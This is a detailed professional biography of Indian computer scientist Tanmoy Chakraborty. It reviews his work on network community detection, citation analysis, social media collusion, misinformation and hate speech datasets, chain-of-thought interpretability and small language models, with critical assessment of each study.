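# Tanmoy Chakraborty: a professional biography

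## Who is Tanmoy Chakraborty, and what was the doctorate about?

Tanmoy Chakraborty is an Indian computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi). He studied networks before moving to large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. He is a professor in two parts of the institute, Electrical Engineering and the Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence (AI), and also holds the Rajiv Khemani Young Faculty Chair in AI. These titles come from IIIT Hyderabad's notice of a talk he gave in July 2026, *Prof. Tanmoy Chakraborty* (2026). An earlier speaker biography, the Indian Statistical Institute's *Tanmoy Chakraborty*, lists him as an associate professor, so the promotion is probably recent. He also founded and leads the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2), a research group that now concentrates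 on small, economical language models.

Chakraborty has worked at IIT Delhi since September 2022. Before that, from May 2017, he taught at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi). The names are similar, but the career summary in IEEE's *Tanmoy Chakraborty* shows that they are different universities.

The doctorate was about networks. A network is a set of nodes and the links between them, such as people and their friendships, web pages and hyperlinks, or scientific papers and citations. Real networks contain communities, which are groups of nodes more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the network. In a network of papers, a community may correspond to a research field. Network scientists have not agreed on an exact definition of a community, and Chakraborty spends much of the thesis arguing about what should count as one.

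### Bengali first, then networks

Chakraborty earned a B.Tech in computer science from Kalyani Government Engineering College in West Bengal in 2009 and an M.E. from Jadavpur University in 2011. According to a list of his student honours at IIT Kharagpur, he was top of his B.Tech batch.

His first papers were about language. The publication list on his old student page at IIT Kharagpur has ten language papers dated 2010 to 2012, most of them on Bengali. Sivaji Bandyopadhyay co-wrote seven of them. Several papers deal with multiword expressions, phrases like the English "kick the bucket" whose meaning does not follow from the separate words. A program that translates or searches text has to recognise such phrases as units. Others deal with reduplication (the doubling of a word) and stylometry (identifying an author by writing style). One of the stylometry papers won a best paper award at a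 student conference in Kolkata in November 2010.

In December 2011 he began a PhD in the Complex Network Research Group at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, advised by Animesh Mukherjee and Niloy Ganguly. Ganguly's list of doctoral students shows that Mukherjee had been one of them, finishing in 2009 with a thesis that treated the speech sounds of the world's languages as a complex network. Chakraborty, who had worked on Bengali text processing, therefore had an adviser who had already studied language and networks together. In 2012 he received a Google India PhD Fellowship and published his first work on networks, which used small stable clusters to find better communities. He defended his thesis on 22 September 2015.

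### Groups that survive a reshuffle

The thesis, *Community Analysis in Large Networks* (Chakraborty, 2015), has four parts. It starts from the problem that many algorithms for finding communities give different answers when the nodes of the same network are entered in a different order.

Most of these algorithms look for the division of the network with the highest modularity, which is the fraction of links that fall inside communities minus the fraction expected if links were placed at random. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find the best division in a large network, so the algorithms approximate it by merging nodes step by step wherever a merger raises modularity, and early mergers constrain later ones.

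Chakraborty and his co-authors looked for groups of nodes that stay together when the order of the nodes changes. They studied eight real networks, including jazz musicians, dolphins, American college football teams, an email network and a power grid. For each network they produced 5,000 orderings, always placing nodes with more links ahead of nodes with fewer, and ran a popular algorithm called Louvain on every one. They used the term "constant community" for a set of nodes that landed in the same community all 5,000 times. Then they collapsed each constant community into a single "super-node", ran Louvain on the smaller network under another 5,000 orderings, and expanded the super-nodes back into their original nodes.

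Average modularity rose slightly in all eight networks. The email network gained the most, from 0.542 to 0.568, while the power grid barely changed (0.936 to 0.937). The drop in variation between orderings was more striking. For the email network, the variance fell from about 7 in 100,000 to about 1 in a trillion, and for the jazz and dolphin networks it fell to zero.

They repeated the test on artificial networks with communities planted in them. A "mixing" setting controls how blurred those communities are, from distinct (low) to nearly invisible (high).

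| Mixing | Modularity of the planted communities | Louvain alone | Louvain after collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| 0.10 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| 0.20 | 0.716 | 0.690 | 0.686 |
| 0.50 | 0.440 | 0.385 | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.298 | 0.219 |
| 0.90 | 0.029 | 0.225 | 0.205 |

Chakraborty writes that collapsing helps to raise modularity here too, but modularity rose at three settings and fell at the other three. A drop isn't always bad, because a division can score higher than the real communities, as Louvain's did by a wide margin at a mixing of 0.70 without collapsing. When the team compared the detected groups directly with the planted communities, collapsing improved the match where the communities were distinct but not where they were blurred.

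Finding the constant communities also takes thousands of runs of the algorithm they are supposed to improve, and Chakraborty himself calls the procedure brute force. It is more useful as evidence about a network's structure. Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier built a network of consonants, linking those that occur in the same languages. Its constant communities were sets that linguists would recognise, such as the aspirated p, t and k.

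The oddest finding was that some constant communities never broke up even though they have more links going out than staying in, which makes them poor communities by the usual definition. Chakraborty noticed that their outside links were scattered over many communities, none of which had as many links to the group as the group had within itself.

### Permanence

That observation became the second part of the thesis and its best-known idea, permanence, a score for how firmly a node belongs to its community. Most earlier measures, including modularity, rate a whole division of the network and treat all members of a community as belonging to it equally. They can also mislead. For example, the best modularity anyone had found for the jazz network was 0.45, compared with 0.98 for the power grid of the western United States, even though the jazz network has much stronger communities.

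At his defence, Chakraborty (2015) showed slides for *Community Analysis in Large Networks* that build the score from two rules of thumb. First, a node belongs where it is if it has more links inside its community than to any one community outside. Secondly, its neighbours inside the community should know each other. For a node v the formula is:

Perm(v) = I(v) / (Emax(v) × D(v)) − (1 − Cin(v))

I(v) is the number of links the node has inside its own community. Emax(v) is the largest number of links it has to any single outside community, and D(v) is its degree, or total number of links. Cin(v) is the clustering among its internal neighbours, the share of pairs of them that are linked to each other. The score runs from 1 for a perfectly placed node down towards −1 for a node in the wrong community.

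A node with four internal links and two external ones has degree 6. Its four internal neighbours form six possible pairs. If five of those pairs are linked, the clustering is 5/6 and the penalty is 1/6. If the two external links go to different communities, Emax is 1, the first term is 4/(1 × 6), or about 0.67, and the permanence is 0.5. If both go to the same community, Emax is 2, the first term halves to about 0.33, and the permanence drops to about 0.17.

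The node's own community and the number of links leaving the node are the same in both cases, so a measure that counts only total external links treats them the same. But in the second case those links go to a single community that the node could plausibly belong to, while in the first the two links are scattered. This is why the formula divides by the largest number of links to any one outside community instead of the total. It also explains how some constant communities can have more external links than internal ones.

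Chakraborty interprets a permanence of zero to mean that neighbouring communities pull a node equally, and suggests leaving such a node on its own instead of forcing it into one of them. In a railway network, the nodes that ended up alone were junctions.

Frank Schweitzer, one of two professors whose feedback Chakraborty addressed at the defence, called the formula only one of different ways to combine the two rules and asked for a discussion of alternatives. The objection is fair, because the rules determine which way the score should move, but not that one term should be a ratio and the other a subtraction. The case for the formula therefore has to rest on how well it works.

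Chakraborty reports that permanence agreed with known communities better than modularity and two other standard scores did when used to judge divisions produced by other algorithms. It did less well at finding communities. The algorithm MaxPerm follows Louvain's strategy but maximises permanence. In the defence slides, Chakraborty compared it with six other algorithms on five networks, averaging over several measures of agreement with the known communities. Of the thirty comparisons, nine show no improvement and another eight show an improvement of 0.02 or less. The large gains, up to 0.87, are mostly over two older greedy methods. The only sizeable gain over Louvain is 0.14, on the railway network.

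In the introduction to his thesis, Chakraborty describes maximising permanence as more successful than state-of-the-art algorithms. He is more candid in Chapter 4, which has a section headed "Reasons behind Moderate Performance". The method is known to favour small communities. This can be useful (in a network of co-authors it picked out subfields), but it counts against the method when the reference communities are large.

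The thesis then extends the score to overlapping communities, since people and papers often belong to more than one. A link that two communities share counts partly towards each. Ranking members by this new score showed that communities were layered, with a core and a periphery, and that nodes tended to link to others with similar scores. On one artificial network, the correlation between linked nodes was 0.645 for the new score and about zero for degree.

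### Fifty years of computer science

Testing any of this requires networks whose communities are already known, and those are scarce. For the third part, Chakraborty and his colleagues built one from computer science papers collected from Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly work. They treated each research field as a known community and each citation as a link. The thesis abstract gives the size of the collection as more than 1.5 million articles, while the defence slides list 3,473,171 valid entries for 1960 to 2010. The thesis describes both a raw and a filtered dataset, which may explain the difference.

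Treating fields as communities can be used to identify which field was leading at a given time. The measure, "inwardness", is the number of citations a field's papers receive from other fields in the first few years after publication, divided by the number of papers. A field with three papers that receive five such citations in total scores 5/3. A large field can't raise its score through citations among its own papers, because these don't count.

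Nearly every time the leading field lost its place, the second-place field replaced it. Inwardness might measure little more than citation fashion, so Chakraborty checked it against US National Science Foundation figures. Inwardness matched the number of grant proposals in each field very well, but matched the grants awarded only moderately. That suggests it tracks what researchers want to work on better than what the funder chooses to pay for.

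The same data gave four measures of how interdisciplinary a field is. One is how evenly a paper spreads its references across fields. A paper that cites a single field scores 0, and one with three fifths of its references in one field and two fifths in another scores 0.67. Data mining, the World Wide Web, natural language processing and computer vision were among the fields that looked interdisciplinary on all four measures. Such fields were moving towards the centre of the citation network over time.

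A study of individual careers found that highly cited researchers tended to work in many fields over a lifetime but only one or two at a time, a pattern Chakraborty calls "scatter-gather." Those who worked in many fields at once received few citations. Few researchers in the data fit the scatter-gather pattern, and the correlation can't show that working this way leads to more citations. Researchers who are already successful may find it easier to change fields.

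### Six kinds of citation history

Inwardness counts only early citations because, on average, a paper's citations peak within about three years and then decline. The fourth part of the thesis shows how much individual papers differ from that average. Chakraborty listed one of his own 2013 papers among the works that had assumed the common pattern.

Sorting papers by their citations per year gave six types:

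- an early peak
- several peaks
- a late peak
- a steady decline
- a steady rise
- everything else

The last type is the largest, at 44.8 percent of papers, so the five real patterns cover only a little over half. The defence slides describe this last type as papers that averaged fewer than one citation a year. Nearly 75 percent of the steadily rising papers appeared in journals, while about 64 percent of those with an early peak came from conferences. Without self-citations, around 35 percent of the steadily declining papers would have fallen into "everything else".

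Chakraborty then used the types to predict how many citations a new paper would collect. Earlier work had trained one model on all papers together. His method first estimates which type of citation history the paper will have, using facts available at publication such as the authors' records, the venue and the range of references. It then predicts the paper's citations from past papers of that type alone. He reports an overall improvement of up to 50 percent over the earlier approach. The first step is the weak point, because a paper sorted into the wrong type gets a prediction based on the wrong past papers. Chakraborty measured how much perfect sorting would improve the results.

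A second application, FeRoSA, recommends papers related to one the reader already has and sorts them by how they relate to it: background, alternative approaches, methods or comparison. Eight experts in natural language processing judged its suggestions for 30 papers. Its precision, roughly the share of suggestions they found relevant, was 0.65, which is 29.5 percent better than the next best system. The team also asked authors about recommendations for their own papers, and the twelve who replied marked about three quarters as relevant. These are small panels, and Chakraborty listed tests on larger datasets as future work in his closing slides.

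According to IIIT Delhi's *Tanmoy Chakraborty*, his thesis won best PhD thesis awards from Xerox Research India and IBM Research India, and he also received a doctoral student project award from the Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE).

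## How did LCS2 begin, and what did it study at IIIT Delhi?

After his doctorate, Chakraborty spent about a year and a half as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland, College Park, according to IIIT Delhi's profile. He probably worked in V. S. Subrahmanian's group, judging by a paper the two wrote with Fabio Pierazzi. It appeared online in August 2017, three months after Chakraborty started at IIIT Delhi. Subrahmanian lists a tenured professorship in computer science at Maryland and six and a half years as director of a research institute there in *V.S. Subrahmanian*.

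In *EC2*, Chakraborty, Pierazzi and Subrahmanian (2020) sorted Android malware into families by combining the outputs of two standard tools, classification and clustering. Security analysts group malware into families because a signature that catches one member can often be adapted to catch its relatives. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it is good at recognising families it was trained on. Clustering groups similar programs without labels, so it can pick up new or very small families. *EC2* reports that the combined method beat several alternatives and worked for both large and small families on DREBIN, then the largest public collection of Android malware, and on a newer collection called Koodous. Malware was a new subject for Chakraborty, but his thesis had also been about finding groups that nobody had labelled in advance.

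### A lab with two leaders

Chakraborty joined IIIT Delhi as an assistant professor in May 2017 and became an associate professor in January 2022. According to IEEE's biography, he also headed the university's Infosys Centre for AI before leaving for IIT Delhi.

He set up LCS2 early in this period, most likely between May 2017 and September 2018. LCS2's news page goes back to 28 April 2018, but the first entries are about Chakraborty's own awards. The phrase "LCS2 member" first appears on 1 September 2018.

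By July 2022 the LCS2 home page listed two leaders, Chakraborty and Md. Shad Akhtar, who also worked at IIIT Delhi. Akhtar was probably not a founder, since Chakraborty's biography says he established the lab and mentions nobody else. Akhtar worked on the language side, and in September 2021 won a grant for a workshop on Indian languages with little training data and on "code-mixed" text, which switches between languages. Akhtar also helped run the misinformation contest described below and co-wrote the hate speech study.

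### Citations as trees

Some of the lab's early work was closely related to Chakraborty's doctoral thesis. In *Go Wide, Go Deep*, Mohapatra, Maiti and colleagues (2019) used 3.9 million papers from Microsoft Academic Search, the source he had used for the thesis, and asked whether the arrangement of a paper's citations provides information that the citation count doesn't.

They turned each paper's citations into an "influence dispersion tree". The tree for a paper P contains P and all the papers that cite it. Each citing paper hangs directly from P unless it also cites other citing papers, in which case it hangs from whichever of those is farthest from P. The tree's depth is the length of its longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of papers at any one level.

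The extreme cases make good sense:

| Work | Citations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garey and Johnson's book on NP-completeness | 13,102 | 4,892 | 34 |
| *Introduction to Algorithms*, a textbook | 6,777 | 4,576 | 8 |
| Jacobson's 1988 paper on internet congestion | 2,577 | 259 | 48 |
| Codd's 1970 paper on relational databases | 2,141 | 437 | 42 |

Researchers cite a textbook as background and mostly don't build on each other's use of it. The papers by Jacobson and Codd started long lines of work.

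Mohapatra and colleagues then argued that influence is greatest when depth and breadth are equal. For a paper with nine citations, the ideal tree is three separate chains of three papers each. To score a real tree, they add up the lengths of all the paths from P to the ends of the branches, subtract the total for the ideal tree, and rescale the result to run from 0 (ideal) to 1.

This score doesn't measure balance. The ideal tree for nine citations has a total of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Nine papers that each hang directly from P also total 9, as does a single chain of nine, so all three trees get a perfect 0. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that these shapes have the same total, yet they still treat a low score as a sign of both depth and breadth. Branching that starts partway down a chain raises the score, because the sum then counts the shared papers more than once.

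The score did well in two tests. The team took 30,556 papers published between 1995 and 2000, ranked those from the same venue and year by their scores after five years, and compared the ranking with how fast citations grew over the next five. The average distance between the rankings was 0.37, against 0.51 when they ranked by citation count (0 means the same order, and 0.5 is about what chance would give). But the team measured growth as a proportion of the citations a paper already had. A paper with 200 citations needs 200 more to double, while a paper with two needs only two, so citation count was a weak baseline.

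The other test used 40 papers that had won "test of time" awards. In 33 of the 40 cases, the new score ranked the award winner first among the most cited 5 percent of papers from the same venue and year. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. The method also assumes that P influenced every citing paper equally, and the data are sparse after 2010. Microsoft has since closed its academic search service, so nobody can update the collection from the same source.

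### Catching people who trade retweets

The lab applied similar thinking to collusion, in which social media users trade retweets, likes or follows to make their content look more popular than it is. On a "freemium" service, customers earn credits by retweeting each other's tweets and spend them on retweets of their own tweets. Many are real people who also use Twitter normally, so programs designed to detect bots, or accounts that all act at the same moment, tend to miss them.

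In *CoReRank*, Chetan, Joshi and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for finding these users and published the code and data. Chakraborty's doctoral student Hridoy Sankar Dutta co-authored the paper and gives a full account of the study in *Detecting and Reasoning Collusive Activities in Online Media* (2021).

The team collected 1,001 tweets that customers had submitted to two services, YouLikeHits and Like4Like, and found 7,784 users who had retweeted or quoted them. Of these users, 329 had also submitted tweets, so the team counted them as known colluders. Four had Twitter's verification badge. The team assumed that verified users mostly follow genuine people, and used the accounts those four followed to build a set of 2,667 genuine users. The full dataset covered 10,451 users and 2.4 million tweets, including everything these accounts had retweeted.

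The method works as follows:

1. Link each user to every tweet they retweeted or quoted. A retweet has a weight of 0.5 and a quote 0.75, because someone who quotes a tweet adds words of their own.
2. Give each user a starting "credibility" based on how unusual the gaps between their retweets are. Colluders often retweet several tweets within a minute, while genuine users may wait for days. Give each tweet a starting "merit" based on the length of its text.
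3. Measure how similar in topic each user's retweets are. Colluders retweet whatever earns credits, so their topics are scattered.
4. Recalculate the merit of each tweet from the credibility of the users who retweeted it, and then the credibility of each user from the merit of the tweets they retweeted.
5. Repeat step 4 until the scores stop changing, and rank the users.

With the weights the team settled on, the credibility of a user u is:

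C(u) = (0.6 × G + 0.6 × s + 3 × t + 0.3 × m) / (4.5 + n)

G is the sum of each tweet's merit times the weight of the link, taken over the n tweets the user retweeted or quoted. The user's starting score is s, the topic similarity is t, and the average starting score of all users is m. Including m keeps accounts with little history from getting extreme results.

Suppose two users each retweeted the same two tweets, with merits of 0.8 and 0.4, and that s and m are both 0.5. G is then 0.6. If one user's topic similarity is 0.6 and the other's is 0.2, their credibilities are about 0.40 and 0.22. Topic makes a big difference here only because they have so few retweets. For users with 100 retweets, the same gap in similarity would move the score by only about 0.01, and the links would matter far more. This fits the team's own test, in which removing the links from the formula cut accuracy by 38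 percent and removing topics cut it by about 7 percent.

To test the ranking, three annotators labelled the remaining 7,451 users and judged 4,732 of them to be colluders. The method's average precision was 0.817, compared with 0.221 for the best rival method that also used no labelled examples. Recall, the share of all colluders found, rose from 0.003 to 0.012, which the team reports as a 300 percent improvement. Both recall figures are low because the test only looked at the top of the ranking. A second version, which starts from some known labels, found 89 percent of colluders, and 93 percent of the users it flagged were colluders.

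There are reasons to discount these numbers. The annotators were instructed to check the time between retweets, which the method also scores, so some of the agreement between their labels and the method was built in. The team describes the basic version as "unsupervised", meaning that it needs no labelled examples, but they chose its weights by trying many combinations and keeping the most precise one, which requires labels. The initial set of genuine users was also easy to separate, since only ten of them had retweeted or quoted any of the 1,001 submitted tweets. All the evidence comes from two services on one platform.

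Dutta describes a later model from the lab that combined users' tweets, behaviour and follower networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.87 at telling colluders from genuine users, up from 0.76 for the lab's first detector. In *ABOME*, Dutta, Arora and Chakraborty (2021) released data from several platforms. In *Weakening the Inner Strength*, Dutta, Diwan and Chakraborty looked for the core users of YouTube's black market. Twitter, now X, has since started selling its verification badge, so the badge is no longer a good starting point for a list of genuine users.

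### Fake news in English, hostility in Hindi

The lab detected collusion mainly from who retweeted what, but for misinformation it turned to the text of posts. The CONSTRAINT workshop, held at the 2021 meeting of AAAI, a large AI conference, covered hostile posts in regional languages during emergencies. Its main attraction was a shared task, a contest in which teams train programs on the same labelled posts and the organisers compare the results on a separate test set. Chakraborty and Akhtar ran it with researchers from IIIT Sri City, IIT Patna and Wipro, an Indian technology company.

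The site for CONSTRAINT links to two datasets. According to a competing team's paper, *Constraint 2021* (2021), the English one has 10,700 posts about COVID-19, of which 5,600 are real news and 5,100 fake. One of the fake posts claims that taking Crocin, a brand of paracetamol, three times a day will keep you safe. The Hindi dataset has about 8,200 posts. *Hostility Detection Dataset in Hindi* (2020) explains that annotators marked each post as non-hostile or as one or more of fake news, hate speech, offensive and defamatory. The dataset was useful in itself because its creators had found no significant Hindi dataset for fake news or hate speech.

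The English task drew 166 team submissions and the Hindi task 44. The best systems used BERT or one of its variants. BERT is a 2018 language model that teams could adapt to a task with a modest amount of labelled text. Scores were high; in *Hostility Detection and Covid-19 Fake News Detection in Social Media*, Gupta, Sukumaran and colleagues (2021) report an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 in English, and 0.97 for separating hostile Hindi posts from the rest.

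Those scores don't mean the programs could check facts. Nothing in the wording of the Crocin post shows that it is false. A program that sees only the post has to go by topics and styles that were common among the fake posts in its training data, and these can change quickly in a pandemic. The Hindi labels are also a problem because the annotators counted clickbait and satire as fake news, which meant a joke could get the same label as a deliberate lie.

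More recent contests focus more on evidence. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a current multilingual fact-checking contest, cites CONSTRAINT as earlier work. It also cites AVeriTeC, a shared task in which programs have to find evidence for or against a claim before giving a verdict.

### Making hateful posts less hateful

The lab's hate speech study went further and rewrote posts. Twitter and Instagram had already tried asking users to reconsider an offensive post before publishing it, and Twitter's researchers found that users who saw such prompts later posted fewer offensive tweets. *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (Masud, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the prompt also suggest milder wording. Sarah Masud, a doctoral student in the lab, and the rest of the team aimed to weaken the hatred rather than remove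 it, because they thought asking for a completely different message might backfire.

They gathered 4,423 hateful English posts from existing datasets. Annotators scored each from 1 to 10, marked the hateful phrases and wrote milder versions. For example, a post saying that an immigrant should be hanged or shot (scored 8) was changed to say that the immigrant should be punished (scored 4). A reader might feel uneasy about a platform suggesting the second version.

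The system, NACL, has three stages. A model based on BERT predicts how hateful a post is, and the system leaves the post unchanged if the score is 5 or less. Another model finds the hateful phrases. A third, based on the text generator BART, rewrites them, and the first model then scores the new post. During training, the rewriter gets a reward equal to 5 minus the new score, so a score of 3 gives a reward of +2 and a score of 8 gives −3.

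Twenty people rated the results. On average, the hate score fell from 7.7 to 4.08, and the rewritten posts got 4.38 out of 5 for fluency and 4.16 for keeping the meaning while reducing the hatred. A simple dictionary of replacements lowered the hate score almost as much, to 4.38, but got only 1.08 for fluency.

The system did worse on posts from Reddit, Gab and Facebook, where its rating for keeping the meaning dropped to between 1.9 and 2.7. Masud and colleagues call the performance across platforms convincing, which is fair only relative to the other systems, which did worse. They also argue that milder posts would spread less, but they relied on a model's prediction of how many comments each version would get and didn't test it by posting both versions.

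Some of the labels are also questionable. Annotators gave the sentence "firefighter is a job for white people" a 2 and the system gave it an 8, which the team lists as the system's mistake. But the team's guidelines reserve 6 and 7 for posts that express racial superiority, so the system's score was arguably closer.

The biggest gap is implicit hatred, which has no obvious phrase to replace. The team left out 1,396 of the original 4,423 posts because they were implicitly hateful or already mild enough, leaving 3,027 pairs of posts for training and testing. Wipro was still testing a prototype when the paper came out.

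*HCDIR* (2023) took up the same task and added a step to detect whether a post is hateful, which Masud and colleagues had left to other software. It then picks out the words that most influenced that decision and rewrites the post around them. General-purpose language models can now rephrase a post on request without a specially written set of examples, so training a separate rewriter is much less necessary.

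## How did the research turn to language models, and what changed at IIT Delhi?

Chakraborty moved from a computer science department to Electrical Engineering when he joined IIT Delhi in September 2022. He remained an associate professor and also became an associate faculty member of the Yardi School of AI, named after Anant Yardi, an alumnus who founded Yardi Systems. Kaushik (2021), in *IIT Delhi alumnus Anant Yardi to gift USD 10 million to institute*, reported Yardi's planned gift in November 2021, when the school was still new.

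Another alumnus, Rajiv Khemani, pays for Chakraborty's chair. Khemani, who graduated in computer science in 1988 and runs the technology company Auradine, pledged US$500,000 to the school, according to IIT Delhi's *Rajiv Khemani Chair for School of AI*. The money must also cover five fellowships for young faculty and other expenses. Holders of the chair must be under 45 and have joined the school within the past six years.

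Chakraborty held the chair by May 2025, when *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) acknowledged its support. His ACM speaker biography, which dates from 2023 or later, lists many honours but not this one, so IIT Delhi probably appointed him between 2023 and May 2025.

### Did the move cause the change of subject?

Chakraborty's descriptions of his own research changed gradually. IIIT Delhi's profile lists network science and data mining first, then natural language processing (NLP) and cybersecurity. The latest event it mentions is a 2018 workshop, so the text is probably from about then. Soon after the move, Information Matters listed his fields as NLP, social computing and graph mining. NLP now came first, but the list did not yet mention building language models.

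The ACM biography is the first to mention "explainable and tiny language models", alongside harmful content and graph neural networks. IEEE's later biography calls them "frugal language models" and lists mental health and "cyber-informatics" as applications. By November 2025, iSIGCSE's *Keynote Speakers* (2025) page for COMPUTE, a computing education conference, described LCS2 as mainly building economical, adaptable and interpretable language models. The page mentions networks only in the title of an old textbook.

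Much of the work predates the move, although the new label came after it. Chakraborty had started out in Bengali text processing, and at IIIT Delhi the lab was already adapting language models to hate speech. Shad Akhtar of IIIT Delhi co-authored a 2023 paper on compressing models, which Ramesh and colleagues cite. The older interests also continued after the move. In 2024, LCS2 announced a paper on graph neural networks and another on the spread of Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, on social media.

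Chakraborty's move to IIT Delhi probably wasn't the main reason his research turned to language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the move, and much of the field turned to large language models at about the same time. At IIT Delhi, the lab's focus within language research shifted to how models reason internally and how much of that ability a small model can keep.

### Inside a chain of thought

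Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. It isn't obvious that they use those steps to reach the answer. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for evidence inside Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. (The lead author is Subhabrata Dutta, not the Hridoy Sankar Dutta who worked on collusion.)

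They used logic puzzles about invented creatures, so the model couldn't rely on facts it had memorised. In one example, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. The team divided the expected reasoning into ten steps. Five are decisions about what to do next, three copy a statement from the question, and two draw an inference.

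The model has 1,024 "attention heads", components that move information between words. To find which mattered, the team replaced the output of selected heads with an average over other puzzles, which removed any information about the current puzzle. With about 400 heads still working normally, the model kept more than 90 percent of its accuracy. The groups of heads for deciding, copying and inferring overlapped heavily, though the team had expected them to be separate. The heads picked out for inference could handle all ten steps.

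The model's behaviour changed about halfway through its layers. In the earlier layers, heads passed information between related creatures. The team trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether two creatures were related, and it worked best on layers 10 to 15. The heads that wrote the answer were all at layer 16 or later.

The team then traced where those heads got the answer. Some took it from the question, some from the steps the model had already written, and some from the solved examples at the start of the prompt. The written steps mattered mostly for the two inferences and the decisions just before them. Llama-2 therefore relied partly on its chain of thought and partly on the question and the solved examples. Taking answers from the solved examples was risky because the same creature could play a different role there.

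This doesn't establish how much each route contributes. When researchers switch off part of a large model, other parts often compensate, so the team traced all the routes with the whole reduced model running. They infer that different sources mean different algorithms, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also studied only one model and one kind of puzzle.

Later work is broader. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) covers six models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes multi-step reasoning as a mixture of sequential work, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation after the fact. It also cites experiments in which models solved complex problems while writing only dots, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the words.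 *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of the written steps to the difficulty of the task. The parallel routes that Dutta and colleagues found are now part of the standard account, but the balance between them in Llama-2 can't be assumed to hold for other models or harder problems.

### What a small model learns from a large one

Ramesh and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". They tested two families of open models, Qwen and LLaMA, on 19 sets of tasks: six in mathematics, eight in commonsense reasoning and five in following instructions. They compared the distilled student with the same model given only ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on examples without a teacher.

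They tried three methods. The first trains the student to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. The second adjusts the student's word probabilities so that it avoids text the teacher would be unlikely to produce. In the third, the student also generates its own answers during training, with the teacher's probabilities as feedback.

The smaller students gained the most on the reasoning tasks:

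| Student | Parameters | Gain in mathematics | Gain in commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.5 billion | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen | 3 billion | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| LLaMA | 1 billion | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA | 3 billion | 3.7% | 4.9% |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that larger student models gain less and that the choice of method hardly matters. Both conclusions hold for reasoning but not for following instructions, where every size of Qwen gained about the same and the methods differed a great deal. One method, copying the teacher's complete answers, didn't help at all.

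A teacher model needs to know the subject, but extra skill beyond that seems to add little. In mathematics, the correlation between the teacher's performance and the student's improvement was −0.01, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, not the 14-billion one. But a teacher that hadn't been trained on the subject could reduce the student's performance by up to 40 percent.

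The "paradox" in the title is that students improved without closely following the teacher's reasoning. The team measured fidelity by the overlap in wording between the student's reasoning and the teacher's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fidelity had a correlation of 0.01 with the student's performance. The teacher still mattered, since heavy random noise in its outputs cut one student's mathematics score from 55.87 percent to 5.85 percent.

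In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues had already found a similar gap in image models. In one experiment, more training data made students match the teacher better, but their accuracy on new images fell. Ramesh and colleagues showed that the gap also exists in language models, across many tasks.

They go too far in suggesting that distillation may lose the teacher's "structured decision-making". Two student models can reason the same way in different words, which would lead to a low fidelity score on a measure based on wording. The team checked their results with a second measure, based on sentence meaning, and got nearly the same ranking. But that measure also compares only texts, and the Llama-2 study showed that a model's written steps are an incomplete record of how it reaches an answer.

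The lab wants to use small models in mental health counselling, among other areas. In May 2024 it announced a benchmark study of how well language models summarise counselling sessions. Because session records are sensitive, a clinic might prefer a model that runs on its own computers. It would also have reason to care whether it can trust a distilled model's explanations as well as its answers.

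### The case for downscaling

Chakraborty states his strongest public position in the title of a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Enough of Scaling LLMs! Lets Focus on Downscaling* (Goel, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025). The paper calls the belief that bigger models and more data inevitably bring better performance "fundamentally flawed".

Their argument starts from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In one well-known law, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) is proportional to its number of parameters raised to the power −0.08, so cutting the loss by 10 percent takes a model about 3.7 times as large. Emissions from training rise in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so each further improvement produces more carbon emissions than the last.

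The paper's headline figure is less reliable. Goel and colleagues write that a 10 percent improvement in performance needs about 329 percent more emissions, but their calculation, 1.1 to the power 12.5, gives 3.29 times the emissions, or 229 percent more. The formula is also doubtful, because they assume that performance equals a constant plus a multiple of the loss and then drop the constant without explanation.

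Their alternative has four stages:

1. Select the most informative training data and cut a large model down into several small ones.
2. Match each small model with text from a particular field.
3. Continue training each model on that text.
4. Combine the models into an ensemble that answers together.

They calculate that an ensemble of eight or more 1-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3-8B would outperform the original at the same cost, but they didn't build one. They took several constants in the calculation from a study of image-recognition networks, and describe those assumptions as "loose".

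Goel and colleagues cite research that gives good reason to doubt the proposed cut from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion, which would remove 87.5 percent of the model. In that research, models became noticeably worse at recalling facts after losing 30 percent of their weights, while their ability to learn from examples in a prompt held up until they had lost 60 to 70 percent. Further training might repair the damage, but that would need to be tested.

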